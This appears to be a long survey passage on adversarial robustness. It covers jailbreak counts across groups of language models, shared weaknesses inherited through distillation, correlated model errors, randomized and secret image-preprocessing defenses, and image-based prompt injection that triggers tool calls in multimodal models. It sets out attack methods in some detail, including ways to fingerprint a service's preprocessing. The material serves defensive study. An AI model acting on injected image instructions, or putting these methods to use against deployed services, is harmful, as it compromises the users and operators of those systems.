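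Choosing the fewest sets that together cover a list of items is called the set-cover problem, and no known fast method always finds the best answer. The attacker also has no complete table, because filling in each entry requires running an attack. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use a greedy method. They search for one attack that breaks as many models as possible, remove those models, and repeat the search on the rest. In the table, this method picks A first and then needs both B and C to break the last two models, so it uses three attacks when two would be enough.

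The greedy count k̂ can be too high but never too low. If every search finds an attack that breaks at least a fraction α of the models that the best possible attack would break, then

k* ≤ k̂ ≤ (1 + (ln τ)/α) k*,

where k* is the true minimum and τ is the number of models the attacker must break. For six models and a perfect search, the count is at most 2.8 times too high. Nobody can measure α for attacks on language models, because that would require knowing the best attack, so the formula does not give an actual error margin for the experiments.

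### Digit classifiers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on three groups of 20 networks that recognize handwritten digits. Networks in the low-diversity group shared a design and training procedure and differed only in their random starting point. The medium group also varied the training data and procedure, and the high-diversity group added several kinds of convolutional network. When attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1, the high-diversity group needed substantially more attacks than the others, and it still needed the most when larger changes were allowed.

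Diversity may not fully explain the high-diversity group's higher score. Sixteen of its 20 networks were convolutional, while the other groups contained only simple networks with one hidden layer. If convolutional networks are individually harder to break, the group would score higher even if its members shared the same weaknesses.

The researchers then trained the high-diversity group on 240,000 new digit images labeled by a single teacher. The number of attacks needed to break 85% of the group fell substantially, while how often attacks broke individual networks did not noticeably change. But the networks now also shared 240,000 training images. Training a second group on the same images with their original labels would have separated the teacher's effect from that of the data.

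### Language models before and after distillation

The language-model experiments used harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and a classifier that judged whether each answer was harmful. The main attack combined two published methods, AmpleGCG and BEAST, which search for a string of text to append to the request. The six-model group consisted of five Qwen models and one Llama, while the eight-model group had models from five developers. Both groups were fine-tuned on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1 and then on text from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

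The table gives the average number of attacks needed per request, which is the published measure multiplied by the size of the group.

| Group and target | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After R1 and Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, break all | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Six models, break half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Eight models, break all | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Eight models, break half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

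Distillation made both groups easier to break, but at different stages. DeepSeek's text had little effect on the six-model group and a large effect on the eight-model group, while the reverse was true of Opus's text.

The researchers tracked how robustness changed in a third group, made up of ten small models, during training on DeepSeek's text. The measure for breaking 85% of the group fell by 15.0%, while individual robustness, the share of attacks that failed, fell by only 5.3%. The group measure also dropped earlier, after a twentieth of one pass through the training data. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues conclude that training on a common teacher creates shared weaknesses that tests of individual models can miss.

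### Common teacher or weaker refusals

Many kinds of fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and this alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose an attacker tries 10,000 strings on six models, and each string has a 10% chance of breaking each model, independently of the others. Each model will almost certainly fall to some string, but the chance that at least one string breaks all six is only about 1%. If fine-tuning raises the 10% to 30% and the models' weaknesses stay independent, the chance that at least one string breaks all six rises to 99.9%, while each model is still almost certain to fall to some string. The group measure can therefore fall much faster than individual robustness even if the models have not become more alike.

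Ruling this out would require a comparison group in which each model learned from a different teacher, or in which all the models trained on text that no model had written. Neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes one. The only related control is to count models that answer the harmful request before any attack as broken from the start. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), a study of backdoors in distilled models, has a more suitable design because it compares distilled students with students that had no teacher.

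The appendix also describes the original six models as base models without safety training. They already refused few requests, which may be why DeepSeek's text made so little difference to them. A base model may also continue the text of a harmful request without giving a usable answer. Fine-tuning that teaches it to answer questions could therefore raise the number of harmful answers, whichever model was the teacher.

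The attacker in these tests also had more access than most real attackers would. The main attack uses the word probabilities of every model in the group, which are available for downloaded models but usually not for closed services. The appendix reports the same trend for AutoDAN, a method that rewrites the whole request and needs only the models' answers. But that comparison used 25 requests for the original models and a separately chosen 22 for the distilled ones, so some of the difference may come from the requests. The tests also covered only one group of six models and one of eight, so it is hard to say how far the results apply to other models.

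Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, come closer to isolating the teacher's influence. They first compared 20 open models using 10,329 text jailbreaks. To measure similarity, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 nearest neighbors of each one in each model's internal encoding. If G and G′ are the resulting sets of neighbor pairs for two models, their similarity is

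|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|,

the share of all the pairs that both models have in common. Jailbreaks that were strong on one model were more likely to work on another when the two were similar, and no highly similar pair showed weak transfer.

They then distilled three teachers into students from other model families, using only the teachers' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To preserve the students' safeguards, they mixed in 5,120 refusals that the students had written before training. Similarity rose in all three pairs, from 0.28 to 0.42 in the largest case, and strong jailbreaks for the students became more likely to work on the teachers, even though the students had never seen a teacher respond to a harmful request.

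The added refusals make weakened safeguards a less likely explanation, but they may have affected which jailbreaks were counted. Angell and colleagues included only jailbreaks above a set strength on the student. If the extra refusals made the student harder to break, the jailbreaks that still qualified may have been the ones that work well on any model. The experiment tested transfer from student to teacher. Two students that move toward one teacher probably also move toward each other, but the researchers did not measure that.

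Other studies suggest that students inherit some weaknesses much more readily than others. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) started with teachers that refused almost every request containing a secret trigger. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behavior, but could inherit much more of it when trained on the teachers' full word probabilities. The triggered response seldom appears in ordinary text, so a student has few chances to learn it. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) found that a general loss of safety can pass to a student even through harmless-looking text, and advises particular caution when teacher and student share a base architecture.

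A language model can become less safe when trained on the outputs of a safer one. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports this result for students trained on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini, on which only 3.1% of jailbreaks worked. Proposed causes include students amplifying the teacher's small flaws and forgetting their earlier safety training. The forgetting could happen with any teacher, so developers should repeat a student's safety tests after distillation, whatever the teacher's results.

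### Do models make the same ordinary mistakes?

Far more models have public answers to test questions than public results under attack, so researchers have studied shared mistakes on a much larger scale. Models can agree just because both are usually right, and a fair comparison has to allow for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use the formula

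κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For example, two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would both be right 64% of the time if they were independent. They would also choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, for a chance agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, κ is 0.42. The full version uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options instead of only its final choice.

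Across 130 models, κ was higher among more accurate models, even when comparing only models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trend. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. A shared developer added only about 2 percentage points to that rate. On a larger leaderboard, a shared developer added 7 points and a shared base architecture added 8.

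Company names were sometimes a poor guide to how similar two models were. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

These comparisons treat all questions as equally difficult, which can make independent models look related. Suppose two models each fail 5% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of both. Each model fails 30% of the test, so if you multiplied their overall failure rates, you would expect both to fail 9% of the questions. But if their mistakes are independent within each difficulty level, both will fail 0.25% of the easy questions and 30.25% of the hard ones, or about 15% overall.

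*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, August 2026), a self-published study, adjusted the agreement between models for question difficulty, using 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median agreement (κ) was 0.498 before the adjustment, and the median correlation that remained afterwards was −0.018. Most of the agreement therefore seems to come from questions that are hard for nearly every model, though only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had enough questions in common to compare. A second test gave ten model services 1,500 new questions and found a small positive correlation between models from different families.

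Goel and colleagues considered this explanation but rejected it because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed data like that used in both 2025 studies and found that adjusting for difficulty greatly reduced the correlations and made some slightly negative.

But the adjustment can also hide real similarity, because it infers a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. If all the models being compared share a weakness, the questions that expose it will look hard. OpenAI's models appeared nearly independent when Jo and colleagues analyzed them alone, but the correlation among them became visible as other companies' models were added. In a more varied collection of open models, groups with similar patterns of success corresponded more closely to shared origins, such as a common contributor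 or model family, than to skills such as mathematics.

The cause of a joint failure matters less to a customer who wants a backup. If both models fail on a question, the backup has failed, even if the only cause was that the question was hard. The adjusted figure helps explain why models fail together, but the unadjusted rate of joint failure on the customer's own tasks is a better guide to how much a second model will help.

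Difficulty does not explain everything outside multiple-choice tests either. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (September 2026), Ross, So and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. For each model, they removed the part of its trades that responded to the gap between a stock's price and its true value, then compared what was left. The remaining parts were more strongly correlated between more capable models, but not significantly more so between models from the same provider. However, with only 21 pairs of models, the study could easily have missed a moderate provider effect.

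*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 15 small models that estimated quantities. The models' average errors on each question correlated at about 0.65 by robust measures, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families.

### Buying from several vendors

The results on ordinary mistakes suggest that a second vendor usually helps, but less than it would if the models' errors were independent. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of a company's questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1%. If both are wrong on 4% instead, the second model still correctly answers 60% of the questions the first gets wrong. Suppose also that they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the joint failures, as pairs did on average on the smaller leaderboard. A company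 that compares their answers would then miss errors on 2.4% of the questions. This is about seven times the 0.33% expected from independent models on four-option questions, but much better than the 10% it would miss with one model.

Each model the company adds reduces the variance of the models' average error by less than the one before. This variance follows the same formula as that of the averaged gradients in M-Attack-V2, so the part due to correlation remains however many models the company uses. In the trading scenarios, one model had a variance of 0.021, and Ross and colleagues estimated that adding models could not bring it below 0.010. By the formula, two models would bring it to about 0.016 and eight to about 0.011, so the second model alone would provide half of the possible reduction.

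A vendor's name is also a poor guide for choosing a second model. Zinner grouped models that tended to fail together, and the groups matched developers hardly better than chance. This is compatible with Jo and colleagues' finding of a link to models' origins, because different companies may use the same base model or teacher, and a single company may sell models with different histories. A buyer can ask vendors which base models and teachers they used, but may not get a full answer. It should also test the candidates together on its own work.

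Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to compare models without an answer key. They collect two models' responses to the same open-ended prompts and measure how much better the responses compress together than apart, after correcting for length and the characters used. Among 38 models from 20 providers, pairs whose responses shared less structure also gave fewer identical wrong answers on unrelated tests. Majority votes by groups of five models chosen with this measure were wrong on 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for equally capable groups. The gain is modest, but the method needs only the models' outputs, so a buyer could apply it to closed services.

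A company that uses one vendor's model to check another's may also get misleading results. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

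None of these figures measures protection against an attacker, who can search for the rare inputs on which several models fail together. In one of Zinner's tests, severely conflicting instructions made joint failure 4.3 times as common. Protection also depends on how a company combines its models. In the table of six models, two attacks can compromise all six when each runs a separate product. If all six must approve the same request before the system acts, neither attack succeeds, because no single attack breaks every model. Attack A would still defeat a majority vote, because it breaks four. For systems that combine models in these ways, the number of models that one input can break is more informative than systemic adversarial robustness, which allows a different input for each model.

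Buying models from several vendors gives little protection if all the models read the same false information. In simulated markets, Ross and colleagues gave every trading model the same commentary, which said that a stock's stated value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were language models, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as they did with random traders alone. Each simulation used copies of a single model, so the results do not show how much a mix of vendors would have helped. But if a company connects three models to one search service or news feed, an attacker can still mislead all three through that one source.

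## Randomizing or hiding the preprocessing

An attacker who needs to match a system's preprocessing has to know what that preprocessing does. Developers can try to keep this from attackers in several ways, which people often confuse with one another.

A service can randomize its preprocessing for each upload, for example by resizing every image to a new random size. An attacker who has read all the code still cannot predict the size, because the program picks it after the file arrives. Developers can instead choose a secret setting at random once and keep it, so that two deployments of the same model differ. An attacker can work out this setting by experiment because it stays the same between queries. Many companies simply leave their settings undisclosed, and these are easier to find because they are often a library's defaults.

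### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) adds two random steps before ordinary image classifiers, which need no retraining. The first step resizes a 299 by 299 image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels, and the second places it at a random position on a black 331 by 331 canvas. The smallest size allows 1,089 positions and the largest only 4, and across all sizes there are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position.

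The researchers tested the defense on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all their networks had classified correctly. On the unaltered photographs, the random steps reduced accuracy from 100% to 97.3% for Inception-v3 and to 99.3% for a larger network.

The table shows how many attacked images Inception-v3 classified correctly. FGSM changes each pixel value in a single step, here by up to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. DeepFool and C&W search in many steps for the smallest change that fools the model. The last row comes from a sample of 500 images.

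| Defense and attacker | FGSM (%) | DeepFool (%) | C&W (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No random steps | 33.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random steps, attacker unaware of them | 52.4 | 98.3 | 96.9 |
| Random steps, attacker prepares for one pattern | 51.8 | 98.2 | 97.4 |
| Random steps, attacker prepares for 21 patterns | 32.8 | 81.3 | 62.9 |

The defense worked best against the attacks that are normally strongest. DeepFool and C&W make their changes as small as possible, so a slight shift of the image can undo them. In one test, the attacker used a canvas only one pixel larger than the image and prepared for three of the four possible positions. At the fourth position, Inception-v3 still classified 97.2% of the DeepFool images correctly. FGSM makes a cruder and usually larger change, which survives resizing more often.

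Xie and colleagues also combined the random steps with a network trained on adversarial examples. The combination classified 86.1% of the C&W images correctly even when the attacker had prepared for 21 patterns. They entered a version of it in a 2017 competition, averaging its predictions over 30 random patterns for each image. It came second among 107 defenses, as the organizers' report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), confirms. The same network without the random steps came 56th.

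In the last row of the table, preparing for just 21 of the 12,528 patterns cut accuracy under C&W by about a third. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that an attack on all the patterns at once would be stronger, but considered it computationally impossible.

### Averaging over the random choices

An attacker does not have to try every pattern, for the same reason that a pollster does not have to question every voter. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, assumed an attacker who knows the network and the range of random transformations but not which one the program will pick. If T is the distribution of transformations and f_y(x) is the probability that the network gives label y to image x, the attacker looks for a small change δ that will

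maximize E[f_y(t(x + δ))] over random t from T, subject to |δ| ≤ ε at every pixel.

Here y is the wrong label that the attacker wants, and E is the average over the random choice of t. The gradient of this average equals the average of the gradients:

∇E[f_y(t(x + δ))] = E[∇f_y(t(x + δ))].

At each step, the attacker draws a few new transformations, computes the gradient for each, averages the gradients and moves the image in that direction. This method is called expectation over transformation, and the extra computation it requires is proportional to the number of draws per step.

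Athalye and colleagues attacked the random resizing defense on ImageNet and reduced its accuracy to 0% with changes of at most 8 out of 255 to each pixel value. They examined nine defenses from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on making gradients missing, wrong or random. Their attacks completely defeated six of those seven and partly defeated the other.

Attackers now routinely use random transformations. M-Attack, which altered photographs to attack commercial multimodal models in 2025, takes new random crops at every step. Xie later helped develop an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image during optimization to help the result transfer to other models. Li and colleagues included this method in their benchmark and combined it with random noise, random shifts and randomly removing patches of the adversarial change. The best combination reduced the targets' average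 accuracy to 42.42% across the surrogates tested.

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) identifies a more basic problem. A random transformation can disrupt an attack only if it changes the model's response, but developers want the model to give the same answer to every transformed version of an ordinary image.

Suppose a model scores a row of four pixels as x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄. Half the time, a random step moves every pixel one place to the right and the last pixel to the front. An attacker who adds (ε, −ε, ε, −ε) raises the score by 4ε without the move and lowers it by 4ε with the move, so the average gain is zero. But the move also reverses the sign of the score for ordinary rows, which makes the model useless. To get the same score either way, the developer has to give all four pixels equal weight. The attacker can then add ε to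 each pixel and raise the score by 4ε every time.

If a model's output for every image stays the same under every transformation, the random step has no effect and the attacker can ignore it. Real models are nearly this consistent only on images like those they trained on, so randomness still disrupts some attacks. The 2022 study found that the protection weakens as a model learns to handle the transformations, and that many random defenses had too little randomness to stop even standard attacks that do no averaging.

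Adding more kinds of transformation makes a defense harder to test, which can be mistaken for security. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner reexamined a defense that applies a long random sequence of image changes. They found that the attack used in the original evaluation was ineffective, so the published results probably overstated the defense's strength. They then tuned the defense as well as they could and designed a better attack on it. In tests on ten ImageNet classes, the usual averaging attack reduced accuracy by 19%, while theirs reduced it by 83%. Adversarial training on images from the new attack made the defended model considerably more robust.

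### Repeated attempts

Fresh randomness also gives an attacker a reason to try again. Suppose an altered image gets the wrong answer on 5% of random draws. The chance that at least one of 60 independent tries succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954,

or about 95%. The attacker can submit the same file each time and needs no further knowledge of the system.

A deterministic defense with the same 5% attack success rate would be safer here. If 5 of an attacker's 100 images work, the other 95 will fail however often the attacker submits them. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) raise this problem in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* and recommend avoiding randomness where possible in defenses meant to withstand an attacker with full knowledge. They also argue that a truly robust defense loses nothing by becoming deterministic, and that researchers can then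 test it more reliably.

A success rate from single attempts does not show how serious the problem is. The average is 5% if every image succeeds on 5% of draws, but also if half the images succeed on 10% of draws and the other half never succeed. After 60 tries, about 95% of the images will have succeeded at least once in the first case and about 50% in the second. Researchers who test a random defense should therefore submit each attack image many times and report how many ever succeed.

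At a 5% success rate per try, an attacker needs 20 tries on average, which gives a service a chance to notice a series of nearly identical uploads. If the service blocks an account after five of them, the attacker's chance of success falls to 23%, although opening more accounts would raise it again. A service could also compute the random choice from the file and a secret key, so that the same file always gets the same preprocessing. But an attacker could slightly change one pixel to get a new random choice.

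Taking a vote helps more. If the service processes each upload five times and returns the majority answer, an attack that succeeds on 5% of draws wins the vote only 0.12% of the time. At least one of sixty submissions would then succeed about 7% of the time. But voting helps an attack that works on most draws, raising a 60% success rate to 68%, and an attacker who averages over transformations is trying to build this kind of attack. For voting to be reliable, the service needs assurance that a small change to the image cannot turn a minority of draws into a majority.

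### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave such a guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Their method adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, independent for every pixel value. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p_B the probability of the next most common. No change to the image with total length below

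R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the result of the vote. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

The formula comes from a limit on how much two overlapping noise distributions can differ. Moving the image by a distance r shifts the distribution of its noisy copies by the same distance. The probability of the leading answer then cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), and the probability of the runner-up cannot rise above Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The two limits meet when r equals R. They hold for any classifier and any method of attack, so knowing σ, the network and the formula does not help an adaptive attacker.

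With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. If an attacker makes a change of length 0.6, the leading answer still has a probability of at least 53%, so the vote cannot change. A system that used the same network and noise but classified only one noisy copy could be wrong up to 47% of the time, and the attacker would probably succeed within a few tries.

The guarantee takes a lot of computation. To calculate the radius for one image, Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies, which left a 0.1% chance that sampling error would make the certificate wrong. Classifying an image without certifying it takes far fewer copies. Accuracy also falls, because the network has to recognize noisy pictures. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it classified 67% of ordinary images correctly, compared with about 76% for a standard ResNet-50. It was both correct and certified against changes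 of length 0.5 on 49% of images. With σ = 1, ordinary accuracy was 44%, and 19% of images were both correct and certified at a length of 2.

These lengths are small compared with those of the changes used to attack commercial models. A length of 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image, changes each value by about a third of one step out of 255. An attacker who changes every value by 16 steps, the usual limit for M-Attack, makes a change of length 24. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies agreed, the certified radius would be only about 3.8σ.

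If the service adds the noise after resizing, the certificate applies to the small image. An attacker who has hidden a wolf in a picture of a sheep will then get a certified answer of "wolf", because the small image shows a wolf.

### Secret and undisclosed settings

Query-based attacks are much weaker when the attacker doesn't know the preprocessing. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, studied attackers who can submit images and see only the resulting label. They put common preprocessing steps in front of a ResNet-18 and measured the average length of the change an attack needed. The table gives their results for the HopSkipJump attack, where a smaller number means a stronger attack.

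| Preprocessing | Attacker unaware | Attacker informed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, nearest neighbor | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, bicubic | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Reduce to 4 bits per color | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Neural network that removes noise | 24.4 | 10.5 |

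An attacker who doesn't know the preprocessing wastes queries on changes that it removes, such as changes to a border that the crop discards. More queries did not solve this in tests with another attack, where the average change stopped shrinking after about 10,000 queries and never became as small as the informed attacker's. In the worst case, not knowing the preprocessing made an attack seven times less effective, and the weakest informed attack did better than any uninformed one.

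The resizing rows overstate how much an attacker loses by not knowing the preprocessing, because the total length of a change grows with the number of pixels. A 1,024-pixel image has 4.6 times as many pixels along each side as a 224-pixel one. Dividing 16.5 by 4.6 gives 3.6, the length for the attack without preprocessing, so the average change per pixel is the same. An attacker who didn't know about nearest-neighbor scaling therefore produced an attack no more visible than an ordinary adversarial example, but missed the chance to make it much fainter. JPEG compression does not change the number of pixels, so the rise from 3.6 to 9.2 is a real loss for the attacker.

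An informed attacker can avoid the effects of resizing and cropping during the search by submitting images that already have the model's input size, which the service's resize leaves unchanged, and running an ordinary attack on them. Suppose the attack finds an adversarial small image z, and M is the matrix that shrinks a large image x to x′. The smallest change to x that produces z is M⁺(z − x′), where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M and can be computed directly. The formula assumes that pixel values can be fractions, so rounding them for a normal image file needs separate treatment.

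An attacker can find the settings with few queries. The attacker first uses about 40 queries to find two images that get different labels but differ by only one step out of 255 in one pixel. Almost any further change is likely to give both images the same label. The attacker then guesses a setting, such as bilinear resizing to 224 pixels, and alters both images in ways the setting would erase. If the guess is right, neither label changes. If it is wrong, at least one label will probably change, and the attacker tries another guess.

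Sitawarin and colleagues tested the method on models hosted by Hugging Face, whose published configurations let them check the answers.

| Unknown setting | Average number of queries |
|---|---|
| Resize to a size and method used by at least two models | 49 |
| Center crop of any size | 52 |
| JPEG compression, quality from 50 to 100 | 70 |
| Resize to any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 |

The first and last rows show that hiding the preprocessing does little to protect a service that uses a default. An unusual size takes about 13 times as many queries to identify, but 632 is still few when one adversarial image can take 10,000. The attacker also needs to identify the preprocessing only once per service and can use the result for every later image. Xiao and colleagues fingerprinted four cloud services with probe images in 2019, and the newer method handles more kinds of preprocessing.

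A deliberately secret setting has the same weakness because there are too few usable choices. Combining every size from 200 to 800 pixels with three resizing methods gives about 1,800 settings, while there are more than 200 billion possible eight-letter passwords. The developer cannot add many more settings because the model has to remain accurate with any that might be chosen. An attack that tolerates small differences may also succeed with a nearly correct guess, which would not work for a password.

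Using a different secret for each deployment forces the attacker to repeat the search each time. At 49 to 632 queries per deployment, this may deter someone who wants to attack thousands of small installations, but not someone interested in one valuable service. Changing the secret regularly would force the attacker to search again, and logging repeated queries might reveal the search.

Hiding the preprocessing protects less against attackers who rely on transfer and send no queries. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, restoring each target's normal preprocessing only slightly weakened a basic attack, even though the attacker did not know the settings. Because attackers cannot know the target's preprocessing, Li and colleagues recommend that they resize images to the surrogate's usual input size and skip the crop.

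### Tests on multimodal models

Recent tests on multimodal models show large gains from random preprocessing, but the attackers in those tests had not prepared for it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, altered photographs so that a model answers a different question from the one the user asked. For example, when a user asks whether a picture shows any cutlery, the model replies as if asked about an animal and names a sheep that is not there. The attack could change each pixel value by up to about 16 out of 255.

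The researchers built the images on one open model, MiniGPT4-llama2, and tested several defenses on it and four other open models. The random resizing uses Xie and colleagues' method, and the random rotation turns the image by up to 15 degrees in either direction. The masking defense, SmoothVLM, runs the model on five copies of the image, each with a random 20% of its pixels blacked out, and returns the majority answer.

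| Attack success rate (%) | MiniGPT4-llama2 | MiniGPT4-vicuna | InstructBLIP | BLIP-2 | BLIVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 96.1 | 91.2 |
| Random resizing and padding | 13.7 | 4.9 | 17.7 | 24.5 | 21.6 |
| Random rotation | 22.6 | 9.8 | 16.7 | 18.6 | 19.6 |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 12.8 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 10.8 |
| Vote of five masked copies | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
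| Answers from three cropped copies | 52.9 | 32.4 | 14.7 | 0 | 47.1 |

JPEG compression is not random, yet it did better than random resizing on four of the five models, so much of the benefit seems to come from changing the image in a way the attacker had not planned for. An adaptive attacker can plan for a fixed, public step like JPEG compression, as the drop from 9.2 to 1.5 in the tests by Sitawarin and colleagues shows.

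Yang and colleagues partly prepared their attack for such changes by optimizing the image at every step over six versions, including scaled, rotated, blurred and noisy ones. This did not protect the attack from random resizing and rotation, perhaps because six versions covered too few of the changes the defenses could make. They did not rebuild the attack for any of the defenses, so the results provide little evidence of how the defenses would fare against an attacker who averages over the right transformations.

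Random resizing was less effective on other pictures. Attacks still succeeded on 17% to 39% of ImageNet photographs and 13% to 35% of pictures containing text. Yang and colleagues do not report how many of the failed images would have worked on a second or third try. If every image had a 13.7% chance on each try, 20 tries would give it about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The vote had the best results, with attack success rates below 4% on ImageNet and below 10% on pictures containing text. Some of the improvement may come from the masking itself, because blacking out a fifth of the pixels changes an image much more than slightly resizing it, and the study did not test masking without the vote. It also did not report how well the defended models answered questions about ordinary images. Masking could make small print unreadable, and the vote needs five times as many model runs.

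The cropping defense collects the model's answers on three partial views of the image, then gives the model those answers along with the full image. It stopped every attack on BLIP-2 but fewer than half of those on MiniGPT4-llama2. Unlike a vote, it leaves the final decision to a model that still receives the whole altered image.

Defenses that disturb fine detail are less effective when the attack is legible text. Chen and colleagues tested two fixed preprocessing steps on pages with a printed instruction at the top, using images built for the undefended models.

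| Tool calls triggered (%) | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| Strong JPEG compression | 21 | 24 | 65 |
| Halve the resolution, then restore it | 4 | 25 | 57 |

Halving the resolution almost stopped the attack on GPT-5.5, but Gemini still followed more than half the instructions. An attacker who knew about this step could try larger letters, though people would notice them more easily. Random masking similarly had no effect on the large hidden letters that Zhao and colleagues used.

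### Which attackers randomness hinders

Fresh randomness is most useful against an attacker who must learn about the system by querying it. Sitawarin and colleagues cite two studies in which small amounts of random noise hindered all the existing attacks that rely only on output labels. These attacks work near the boundary between two labels, where noise makes each answer nearly a coin toss. Suppose a small change to the image raises the chance of one label from 50% to 51%. To detect the difference with reasonable confidence, the attacker would need about 20,000 queries for each version of the image. The method for recovering hidden settings also depends on consistent labels, so random noise should slow fingerprinting.

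This protection disappears if the attacker can download the model, or a closely related one, and compute gradients locally. The attacker can then average over the random transformations in advance, without sending queries that the service might detect. Many products built on public encoders are exposed in this way.

Random resizing also interferes with images that change content when a library shrinks them, because the library samples different pixels for each output size. If a service uses nearest-neighbor scaling to shrink a 4,000 by 4,000 image to a fixed width of 299 pixels, the attacker has to control about 0.6% of the pixels. If the service picks a random width from 299 to 330, the attacker has to control up to 20% to be sure of the result. Altering that many pixels makes the hidden picture much harder to disguise, but area scaling offers stronger protection without randomness.

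Randomness in the resize cannot stop an attack on the decoder, which opens the file first.

The number of attempts depends on the attacker's patience and on where the attacker places the image. Someone who submits a forged document with a loan application may get only one chance, so a defense that stops 95% of attempts is valuable. But an altered image on a public web page gets a new random draw each time an AI agent loads the page. At a 5% success rate, a thousand visits would produce about 50 successful attacks, and each agent's operator might see only one ordinary page view.

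## Deliberate diversity in software and in groups of models

Deliberate diversity makes systems differ from one another, so that an attack on one is less likely to work on the rest. This is distinct from random preprocessing, which makes a single system unpredictable. Software engineers debated deliberate diversity for decades before AI developers adopted it, and much of their evidence applies to shared image libraries and shared models.

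### The argument against a software monoculture

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made the best-known case for diversity in *CyberInsecurity*. Worms, which are programs that copy themselves between computers, had recently spread through millions of Windows machines. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer could reuse the same attacks on new targets because nearly all computers had the same vulnerabilities.

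Geer and colleagues distinguished redundancy from diversification. A second identical server protects a company against a random fault, such as a broken disk, but an attack that defeats the first server will also defeat the second. Only a different kind of computer limits the damage from such an attack. Geer and colleagues wanted governments to treat Microsoft's dominance as a security problem. Their publisher, a computer industry association, had an interest in this conclusion because it had warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft. It stated, however, that the authors had reached the conclusion independently.

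Bruce Schneier, one of those authors, later qualified the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He pointed out that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, and that computers with the same operating system still had different firewalls, antivirus programs and updates. Diversity also costs money and requires expertise, and experts may secure one system better than less experienced staff can secure two. Two operating systems also provide far less variety than the hundreds of kinds of potato that protect traditional farmers in South America.

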